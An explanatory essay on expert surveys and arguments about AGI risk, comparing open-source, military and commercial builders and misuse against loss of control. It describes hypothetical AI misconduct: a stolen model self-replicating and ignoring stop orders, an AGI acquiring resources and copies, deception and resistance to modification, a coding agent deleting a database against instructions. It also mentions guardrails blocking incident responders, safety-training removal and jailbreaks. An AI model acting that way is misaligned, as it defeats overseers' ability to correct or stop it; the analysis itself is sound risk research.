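# What experts think about misuse, loss of control and the routes to AGI

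## The three routes and the two kinds of danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Since at least 2009, researchers have asked specialists what could go wrong when someone builds one. The specialists disagree about whether it would be worse for the first AGI to come from an open-source project, a military or a company. They also disagree about whether the greater danger is people misusing the system or the system escaping human control. These disagreements are related, because an expert who mostly fears misuse will want to know who controls the system, while one who mostly fears loss of control may care about the builder only because some builders work more carefully than others.

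Studies set different thresholds for AGI. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses the term for "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans", and warns that other authors define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires AGI to do most economically valuable work. It distinguishes this from "high-level machine intelligence", a term used in some expert surveys, which requires machines to outperform people at every task. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two experts who both give a 10% chance of disaster may therefore be thinking of quite different systems.

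### Who pays, who controls, who can obtain it

A route is the kind of organisation that first builds AGI and decides who may use it. The usual three come from the 2009 survey. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* records that the questions covered a first AGI built by an open-source project, the US military or a company focused on profit.

The three labels describe different things. "Open source" describes who can obtain the system. "Military" describes who commands it and, usually, who pays for it. "A company focused on profit" describes control and motive, but leaves open whether the company sells access, keeps the system in house or publishes its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. Funding, control and access can vary independently. For example, a defence agency can pay for a university project whose professor makes all the decisions and puts the code online,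 and it is unclear which of the three options a respondent would choose for that project.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, avoided the problem by recording the attributes separately. They found 72 active AGI projects. About half were in private corporations, about half published source code, and nine had identifiable military connections. A cluster of academic projects stated purely intellectual goals, and many of these had funding from military research agencies such as DARPA. The survey used broad criteria, counting any military funding or collaboration as a connection and any project with some AGI-related code online as open. They found no major strategic military programme, but they searched only public sources, mainly in English, which would not have revealed a secret one. The data are also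 six years old.

The overlaps have grown since. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to companies that sell chatbots to the public, including OpenAI and Google. The Chinese company Zhipu has taken investment from state funds, sells its models and publishes the weights of many of them, so it fits all three labels if "military" is read broadly as "state". CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, from a Georgetown University policy centre, describes work at about 30 organisations under a Chinese plan for research toward general AI. A respondent who reads "military" may therefore picture either a secret government laboratory or a ministry buying from a contractor, and the two may carry different risks.

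### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. Their definition would exclude a military that built its own AGI and turned it on its own citizens, because the military would be both developer and user. Some people fear exactly this from a military builder, so the wider definition is better for discussing the routes.

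Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues define it as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes, where the system does not realise what its output will do, as when an agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance and burns it out.

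Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or the distribution of power rather than from one malicious user or one misaligned system. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of automation around nuclear weapons. If states stop trusting the computers in their command systems, deterrence can weaken even though no weapon has misfired and nobody has attacked. Both groups say their categories overlap.

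Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Misalignment could cause this, and so could a person who wants it to happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science backed by 33 governments, names two requirements for the scenarios that researchers usually discuss: a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, and it must use them. It might use them because of a technical fault or because somebody designed it to. Comparing misuse with loss of control therefore means comparing a cause with an outcome, and the first can lead to the second.

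*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that several of the specialists surveyed were more concerned about AGI itself, while others were more concerned about misuse by the humans who controlled it. Experts in either group could still think the other danger was real.

### Ways of losing control

The more familiar picture is of a system that resists its operators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the full text, which lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification among the sources of that risk.

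People can also lose control gradually, without a struggle or a clear moment when it happens. They hand over one decision after another because the machine is quicker or cheaper, and at some point they can no longer take those decisions back. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes loss of control that accumulates through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern collective life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, so readers interested in the gradual version may need to look under systemic risks.

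Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Most writers, they say, never define the thing that people are supposed to lose. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An entity, which may be a person, a court or a whole society, needs four things for that:

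- It must be able to set goals and revise them.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which cyberneticians call requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts must agree well enough with its own.

Breaking any of the four is enough. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence leaves a court with more to check than it can handle, the court can no longer reliably establish what happened. It has lost that power without anyone else gaining it, even though no AI is directing the judges or trying to get anything from them.

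The logic seems right, and it removes the assumption that control is a fixed quantity that must pass to someone. But it makes forecasting harder. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense doesn't require anything like superintelligence and has long been possible. Its probability would be close to one, and forecasters could infer almost nothing from it about extinction. Chin and colleagues propose always specifying who has lost control and at what level, whether a person's daily life or humanity's future.

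Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort loss-of-control outcomes by severity and by how hard they are to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. Their scale runs from "deviation", which does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. They also show how much official definitions differ. A coding system that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions counts as loss of control under the EU code but not under the 2025 international report's definition, because regaining control was easy.

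"Losing control" of something can also mean that other people now have it. Stix and colleagues found that US defence documents use the phrase for adversaries gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and nuclear regulators use it for missing radioactive material. An AI developer can lose control of a model in this sense through theft, or deliberately by publishing the weights, after which it cannot recall the copies. Survey questions often don't specify which meaning is intended, so an expert who selects "loss of control" because they fear theft will be counted as fearing the system rather than people.

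### A stolen model that its thief cannot contain

Suppose a company trains a capable model and keeps the weights on its own servers. A criminal gang copies them, strips out the safety training and orders the model to break into banks and lock their records for ransom. The model obeys. Weeks later, after collecting the ransom, the gang tells it to stop. By then the model has placed copies of itself on machines the gang does not know about, and the copies keep attacking.

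The attacks that the gang ordered are misuse on either definition. Read literally, Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment would also cover them, because the model may well know that its developer would object. But Shah and colleagues classify cases by who has the bad intent, and so far that is the gang, so the case still counts as misuse. Once the copies ignore the order to stop, the model is acting against both developer and thief, and misalignment becomes the natural category. If the order never reached the copies, though, the later damage may be closer to a mistake.

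The date of the loss of control depends on the definition. The company cannot direct, modify or shut down the stolen copy from the night of the theft, which satisfies the EU code if "humans" means the developer's staff. A US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote covers any system operating beyond the scope that its "designers or operators" intended, and the designers did not intend the model to rob banks. Under the 2025 international report's definition, control has not yet been lost, because the model must be outside *anyone's* control and the gang still controls it. That changes only when the copies stop obeying, and only if there is no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. For Chin and colleagues, the date depends on whose control is meant.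 The company lost control at the theft, the banks lost it when their records locked, and the gang lost it last.

The test above would not class the theft as a structural risk even if the company had guarded its servers badly because it was racing a rival, since better security at that one firm would have prevented it. Someone who thinks every firm was under the same pressure, and that some model was bound to be stolen, will not find that very convincing.

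The same event can therefore be correctly classified as both misuse and loss of control. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. When survey categories overlap like this, the probability of misuse or loss of control is the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability of both together. An expert thinking of the stolen model might put 5% on catastrophe from each, and if both estimates refer to the same scenarios, the total is 5%, not 10%. This applies to any study with overlapping categories, including the Delphi panel of 272 experts.

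### Why researchers ask experts

There is no record of AGIs built by militaries, companies or open-source projects from which to calculate how often each route ends badly. Waiting for one is not much of an option, because people must prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind them, a problem Shah and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Climate scientists had faced a similar difficulty, and Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted their questionnaire in particular from one that asked specialists how strongly airborne particles affect the climate. Kilian and colleagues also judged the problem too complex for ordinary measurement, so they had experts rate the likelihood and impact of 47 possible conditions of AI development. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 now provide some record of lesser failures, but drawing conclusions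 about AGI from them takes judgement, and experts disagree. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and some give it a modest chance but worry because the harm would be so severe. Goertzel and colleagues thought expert opinion was among the best guides available but still advised taking it with "multiple grains of salt".

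## The 2009 survey on open-source, military and commercial builders

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence. Most of their questions were about when human-level AI would arrive and which technical approach would produce it. They also asked how likely a bad outcome would be with an open-source, military or commercial builder. Specialists have rarely been asked for such estimates. They published highlights in a magazine in 2010 and the full paper in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* in 2011.

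### The participants and the question

Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics in AI or related fields, including six PhD students. The other ten were three research leads at independent AI organisations, three research leads at information technology organisations, two researchers at large corporations, an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research. Goertzel and colleagues list no military officers or government officials, so the people judging how a military would handle AGI were mostly experts on AGI rather than on the military.

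Baum and colleagues adapted a climate questionnaire from a 2006 study by Morgan, Adams and Keith of aerosol forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that airborne particles cause. Researchers doing such work usually ask each expert for a range of values with probabilities, rather than a single best guess, and question the experts separately so that group discussion does not mute extreme views. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) argues that judgements in this form can be a valuable addition to other evidence on a policy question.

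The questions about dates followed this model closely. Participants gave a best estimate for each milestone and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it, and the survey team asked each person individual follow-up questions. For the questions about builders, participants gave only one probability per route. Better measurements of aerosol forcing can show which climate scientists' estimates were close, but only one kind of builder can be first to AGI, so nobody will observe what would have happened with the other two.

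Participants estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity outcome" if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from each of three builders: an open-source project, the United States military and a private company focused on commercial profit. In the Turing test, a machine tries to convince a person in written conversation that it is human.

That is the wording in the magazine and in the caption to the paper's chart of the answers. AI Impacts, which describes both the paper and the survey form, says the question asked about a *strongly* negative outcome and gives the third builder as a private for-profit software company. The word "strongly" could matter quite a lot, because someone who expects a company's AGI to leave most people somewhat worse off, but not to do anything terrible, might answer 50% without it and 5% with it. If participants saw the stronger wording, their figures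 are more alarming than the published caption suggests.

### The answers

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly". Four experts put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% whichever builder came first. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The rest, 17 people if everyone answered, thought the builder made a difference but disagreed about which was worst.

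The four very worried experts may not be the same four who gave equal figures, so the two results don't show that four experts thought humanity was probably doomed regardless of who built AGI. Someone who answered 70% for open source, 90% for the military and 80% for a company would be very worried but still think the builder mattered. An expert who answered 5% for all three would think the builder made no difference, without being very worried about any of them.

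The chart in the journal paper plots each participant's three estimates, with a cross for open source, a square for the military and a triangle for the company. Participants appear in the same order as in a chart of their predicted dates, so readers can compare how soon each person expected AGI with how badly they expected it to go. Neither the magazine article nor AI Impacts' account gives an average for any route or the number of experts who ranked it worst, so neither supports a claim that experts feared the military most, or open source most. AI Impacts reports only that the paper describes a lack of consensus.

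An average would not have helped much anyway. If half the group had answered 60% for the military and 20% for a company, and the other half had answered the reverse, both averages would be 40%. The group would look indifferent even though everyone in it had a strong view.

Goertzel and colleagues do not report how many experts worried more about AGI itself and how many worried more about misuse, or which probabilities each group gave. The four people who gave equal figures may have been those who worried more about AGI itself, since an AGI that nobody can control is about as dangerous whoever has it. But an expert with that worry could still have given unequal figures because they trusted a military laboratory to contain it better than a start-up would.

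The split probably also depended on how capable a machine each expert had in mind. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, mention an argument that a highly advanced AGI going wrong on its own may be less of a risk than a moderately advanced one used by someone with immoral aims. Two experts could accept that argument and still take different sides because one was picturing a useful tool and the other something much cleverer than its makers.

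### Risk given a route and a route's contribution to total risk

Each 2009 estimate is a conditional probability. An expert who answered 40% for the military meant that if the military built AGI first, the chance of a negative outcome would be 40%. That figure doesn't measure how likely the military is to be first, and AI Impacts' list of the survey's topics includes no question about that.

Most people who ask which builder is the most dangerous want to know something that depends on both numbers. A route's contribution to total risk is the chance that it comes first multiplied by the chance of harm if it does, and the total is the sum over all the routes:

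P(harm) = Σ P(route is first) × P(harm | route is first)

Suppose an expert gives the following figures, which are invented.

| Builder | Chance of harm if first | Chance of being first | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source project | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Military | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Company | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| All three | | 100% | 24% |

This expert thinks a company is the safest of the three builders, and half as likely as the military to cause harm. But companies account for 15 of the 24 percentage points of risk, more than the other two together, because the expert thinks a company will probably build AGI first. An accurate headline about this expert's view could therefore call companies either the safest builders or the source of most of the risk.

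Which figure is more useful depends on the decision, and the first column is the better guide to who should build AGI. A government that used the last column instead might ban companies from building AGI because they contribute the most risk. If the other two builders kept their relative chances, open source would then come first 40% of the time and the military 60%. The total risk would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 36%, which is 1.5 times what it was before the ban.

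A charity choosing where to spend money on safety cannot change who builds AGI and can only make some builders a little more careful. If it reduces the chance of harm from a company by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, total risk falls by 1.5 percentage points. The same proportional improvement at the military, from 40% to 36%, lowers total risk by only 0.6 points. The last column is therefore the right guide for this decision, at least if careful work costs about the same in both places.

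The ban raises a further complication, because a conditional probability includes whatever else would tend to be true if the condition held. An expert may give the military a high figure because a military would be most likely to win the race during a war or an arms race, and the war would account for much of the harm. If the same military were handed the project in peacetime, the risk might be well below 40%. The risk could also be higher, if the ban itself alarmed rival states. The 2009 question did not separate what the builder does from the circumstances in which that builder comes first.

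The survey lacks figures for how likely each builder was to be first, but it still supports some conclusions about total risk if one of the three was certain to be. The four most worried experts gave figures above 60% for all three builders, so their total risk must also exceed 60%, because it is a weighted average of those figures. For experts who gave the same figure for all three, that figure is the total. For everyone else, the total depends on how likely each builder was to be first.

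That assumption is doubtful. The question left out university laboratories, although about half of the participants were academics, and every military except the American one. An expert who trusted the Pentagon and feared the Chinese army, or the reverse, could not express that view.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The 21 respondents were not a random sample of AGI researchers. AI Impacts points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably far more optimistic than others about how soon it will arrive. Even in a random sample this small, a result of four in 21 would be compatible with a true share of roughly 8% to 40%.

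The median AGI-09 participant gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2040. Goertzel and colleagues compare their results with a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. In that poll, 41% said computers would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

Experts can expect AGI soon without expecting it to go well, but their comments gave Goertzel and colleagues the impression that hope for a very good outcome motivates much AGI research. People who expect a disaster have less reason to join the field, so self-selection probably lowered the estimates of harm. It did not exclude pessimists entirely, given the four answers above 60%.

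Ben Goertzel, who co-authored the survey, also had a stake in the comparison. By 2012 he was working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel and Pitt write that they intuitively prefer the open approach, though they accept that there are arguments against it. Nothing suggests that this influenced the answers, but a repeat survey by researchers with no project of their own would be reassuring.

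The Turing test makes the answers harder to interpret than any of this does. Some participants asked which version they should imagine, and the survey team told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might trick its way through the five-minute version. Participants who did not ask may have pictured either one. Participants also disagreed about how capable a machine would have to be to pass. One thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier, because a machine clever enough to hold a human conversation would also have to hide how much cleverer than a human it was. On that view, the first AGI to pass the test is already a brilliant scientist, and a military that owned one could do almost anything with it. AI Impacts suspects that the survey team had an ordinary social conversation in mind, and a machine that could manage little else would be useful mainly to advertisers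 and fraudsters. Two experts with the same opinion of the military could give it 10% and 70% because they were thinking of these different machines.

"Negative" is also open to interpretation. One participant predicted that computers would do almost all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour, eliminating most decently paid jobs. Another looked forward to early access to "a long and pleasant retirement for everyone". Both could be describing the same event. Goertzel and colleagues call the loss of jobs disruptive but not necessarily bad, but a participant who disagreed might have given all three builders a high figure without expecting anyone to die. The reported question also sets no date by which the harm must occur and does not require the first builder to have caused it. If an open-source project came first and an army then used its code in a war, a participant could reasonably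 have counted the result against open source.

The participants were also picturing a different industry. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers more than it needed money, and several preferred modest grants for a variety of groups to a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Under those conditions, a group of volunteers had a real chance of being first. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. Companies now train the leading models in data centres that no group of volunteers could pay for, and the best-known open models come from firms that train them privately and then publish the weights. Expert opinions from 2009 about volunteers developing AGI in public may have little relevance to a finished model that anyone can download.

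A count of AGI projects by Fitzgerald and colleagues, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), shows some of the shift towards companies. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of projects in private corporations rose, while the numbers in universities, with military connections and in the United States fell. The changes were small. Because the count gives every project equal weight, it cannot show how far ahead the largest companies were.

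Somebody may already have met the survey's condition. *Turing's Ghost in the Machine*, a Mindplex magazine article on the case that AGI already exists, reports that in 2025 people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did actual humans. If that counts as passing the Turing test, and if GPT-4.5 counts as an AGI, which is a much larger claim, then a company came first and the questions about the other two builders are now counterfactual. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people disagree even about whether language models have passed the test.

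### Later surveys

No published survey since 2009 appears to have repeated the three-way question. The closest is an informal poll taken at a conference in January 2011, which Sandberg and Bostrom report in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents estimated the probability that each kind of organisation would be the first to develop human-level machine intelligence. Industry, academia (which the AGI-09 question had left out) and the military or government received the most support, with no statistically significant difference between them. Open-source projects generally received less.

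In a separate question, respondents judged how good or bad the eventual consequences would be, on a five-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Many put a lot of weight on both extremes, which a single probability of a "negative outcome" would not have shown. They answered for machine intelligence in general rather than for each builder, so their answers cannot be used to rank the routes.

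Respondents who gave open source a higher chance of being first also tended to give a higher chance to an extremely good outcome, with a correlation of 0.64. It was one of only three correlations that stayed significant after Sandberg and Bostrom corrected for the large number of pairs they had tested. General optimism seems the likelier explanation, because a person who expects volunteers to succeed against large organisations may expect most other things to go well too. The same pattern would appear if respondents believed that open source was the safest route, but open source was a minor contender in most answers, so its safety could not have moved many people's overall forecasts very far. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the whole poll with "a large grain of salt".

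Other surveys did not specify who would build AGI. In 2011, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants in the same conference series to ask when AGI would appear and whether it would benefit humankind. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, 60 people replied and about 85% expected a benefit. Experts surveyed for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from superintelligence at about one in three. A shortage of respondents is no longer the obstacle to asking about builders. AI Impacts' table of expert surveys lists a sample of 1,714 for the 2023 survey, about eighty times the number who answered at AGI-09.

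More recent work does offer figures for who might come first. For IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked forecasters and subject-matter experts whether a project led by the US government would be the first to build and acquire an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%, with an average 90% confidence interval running from 11% to 61%. Participants also divided the possibility into five arrangements:

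- a consortium under government leadership (14%)
- a single private contractor (9%)
- a government laboratory (4%)
- a company that the government nationalises (4%)
- a company that the government legally compels to build the system (3%)

Private companies could do much of the work in four of the five, so a respondent in 2009 might have hesitated between "military" and "company" for any of those four.

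If the government led such a project, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it, and 54% that a civilian department would. The chances for the five arrangements add up to 34%, and 46% of that is about 16%. This is a rough estimate because multiplying two group averages is not the same as averaging each person's own product, and a system that speeds up research tenfold may not be an AGI. It could still be a first guess at the military's chance of being first in a table like the one above. IAPS's figures do not cover how dangerous each builder would be, and nobody seems to have asked one group of experts to estimate both the danger and the chance of being first.

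## Arguments about open release

Without such estimates, people who think the open route is the most dangerous, or the safest, have to argue from what happens when a powerful model becomes public. The company that trained the model now usually decides whether to publish the weights. A military could face the same choice, so an argument against open release isn't an argument against any particular builder.

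### From one release to many misusers

Opponents of open release start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights, which its supporters also accept. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, favour openness but count this among its drawbacks, because a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release cannot repair the copies other people hold. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can change it or switch it off.

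Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and more training can undo that. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that stripping the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

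The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies of an open model. Companies that sell access to closed models can look for suspicious requests and ban the customers who make them, but nobody can do this when a model runs on a private machine. A licence is a poor substitute for this monitoring. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work that the licence prohibited.

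The last step concerns numbers. Suppose each person with unrestricted access to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If n people have access and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.1% for a thousand people and 63% for a million. These figures are invented, and assuming independence favours the argument that wider access increases the risk. If the same obstacle stops every attacker, such as an ingredient that nobody can buy, a million attackers are no more dangerous than one.

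Aguirre thinks that releasing AGI would end human control, in addition to enabling misuse. An AGI without guardrails could earn money, rent servers, hire people and run more copies of itself. He compares it to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which is very hard to eradicate once it has spread. In his scenario, people lose control gradually, and by the time they object, no institution can reverse course quickly anymore. Meanwhile, the systems improve themselves, which people cannot do. If he is right, open release increases the risks of both misuse and loss of control, so experts who disagree about which is greater could still agree to keep the weights private.

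Aguirre expects a released AGI to gather resources because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. Even if today's training doesn't produce systems like that, a few of the millions of users would probably tell a copy to look after itself, just to see what happened. Aguirre's premise that nobody could contain such a system is weaker, because closed developers might be able to if they still had better systems. Aguirre concedes that AGI would help defenders too, but thinks the United States and its allies would gain little because they already have excellent physicists and virologists. That seems less convincing for jobs where even rich countries are short of experts, such as securing a hospital's computers.

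His argument also applies to a stolen model or one that copies itself out of the laboratory. He thinks keeping the weights private is safer only while the builder's security holds, and he concludes that nobody should build AGI until they can definitely keep it under control.

### The case for open AGI

Eiras and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about AGI, though they call all discussion of its risks highly speculative. Their argument depends on whether developers have achieved "technical alignment", meaning that a system behaves as its creators and providers intend.

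Eiras and colleagues don't believe that anyone could contain an AGI that developers haven't aligned, so the difference between open and closed models would start to break down. The choice matters before then, because open models let far more scientists work on alignment and expose failures early, and the public could use them to monitor closed systems. This is a good reason to publish the weaker models that come before AGI, but a much poorer reason to publish AGI itself, because the warning would come too late. Containment may also be a matter of degree, since one laboratory has a better chance of containing a misbehaving system on its own servers than a million people with copies do.

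If developers have achieved alignment, the danger comes from whoever owns the system. A company or government could use an obedient AGI to escape the checks that now restrain it. This risk arises mainly on the closed routes. Open release would let regulators, consumers and rivals use AGI to keep each other in check. Eiras and colleagues also hope that open AGI could help societies coordinate and settle conflicts, although they accept that alignment research is far from making this possible.

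Publishing weights may spread power unevenly, because an organisation with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. The same AGI will also obey a terrorist as well as a regulator. Eiras and colleagues answer that the worst weapons require materials, laboratories and delivery systems that information can't replace. The disagreement is largely about whether many AGI owners could restrain one another, or whether one attacker could do enormous damage before anyone else could respond.

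### Outside scrutiny and faster defence

Other arguments for openness come from ordinary software. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told a US Senate forum that open code works like peer review, with a vast community finding and fixing flaws. The comparison fits a model's weights badly. A programmer can read code and spot a mistake, but nobody can do that with billions of numbers. Casado also claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how these models reason, which was far too strong. And a repaired version doesn't replace the flawed one on an attacker's computer. Outsiders do learn things from weights that they couldn't learn through a company's website, though. The UK's AI Security Institute needs them for some of its own safety research, as it explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

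The best recent example for defenders of openness is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. Hugging Face's security team first asked a leading American closed model to help analyse the attack, but its guardrails hindered the work because, the company told Fortune (2026), such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). It could run this model on its own machines, so the analysis didn't send any attacker data or credentials outside the company, a benefit that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions.

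Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates models, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case does show that safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders. But closed developers could fix much of that by loosening restrictions for verified security teams, and OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. A team that can't send data outside its organisation would still need an open model.

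Many people who argue for openness would profit from it. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from free models. Hugging Face hosts such models. Özcan and colleagues note that a firm may also give a model away to increase demand for its other products. A commercial strategy can change. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta would build AGI and "open source" it, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface that Meta controls.

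Closed developers have the opposite interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with hacking skills close to the best. Those models compete with OpenAI's own. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", in a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

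### Marginal risk

A criminal who can't get a model's weights still has other options. He could trick a closed model into helping, use an older open model or look things up. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway:

marginal risk = P(harm if released) − P(harm if withheld)

If the chance of some disaster is 5% with the release and 4% without it, the marginal risk is one percentage point. The marginal risk can be negative if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

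The second term is certainly above zero. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can patch its closed model after a jailbreak is found, and some models are much harder to misuse than others. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. An open model can therefore add risk even if a closed one has been just as capable for months.

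Eiras and colleagues concluded in 2024 that openness adds little risk in the near to medium term. On hacking, they argued that AI models were poor at inventing attacks unlike those in their training data, and that scanning the internet for machines with known weaknesses was easy to detect. Later evidence weakens the first argument. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than finding unknown flaws because the fixes revealed where the weaknesses were, but a few days' head start is enough for an attacker. Eiras and colleagues did say that progress might change their assessment.

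Judging releases one at a time can also miss how much risk they add together. If ten successive models each add half a percentage point to the risk, no single release is very dangerous, but the total rises by about five points. A developer can say that its model adds nothing because a rival published a similar one last month. That may be true, and it's relevant to that developer's decision, but a government writing one rule for every developer has to consider the total.

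### How far open models lag

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Researchers have produced several estimates of it in 2026:

- Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months between January and May, using an index that combines many benchmarks.
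- AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks.
- The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier, and similar on hacking to one released four months earlier.
- In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.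 They also think their method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best systems.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated company networks. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at an estimated cost of $46 a run, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

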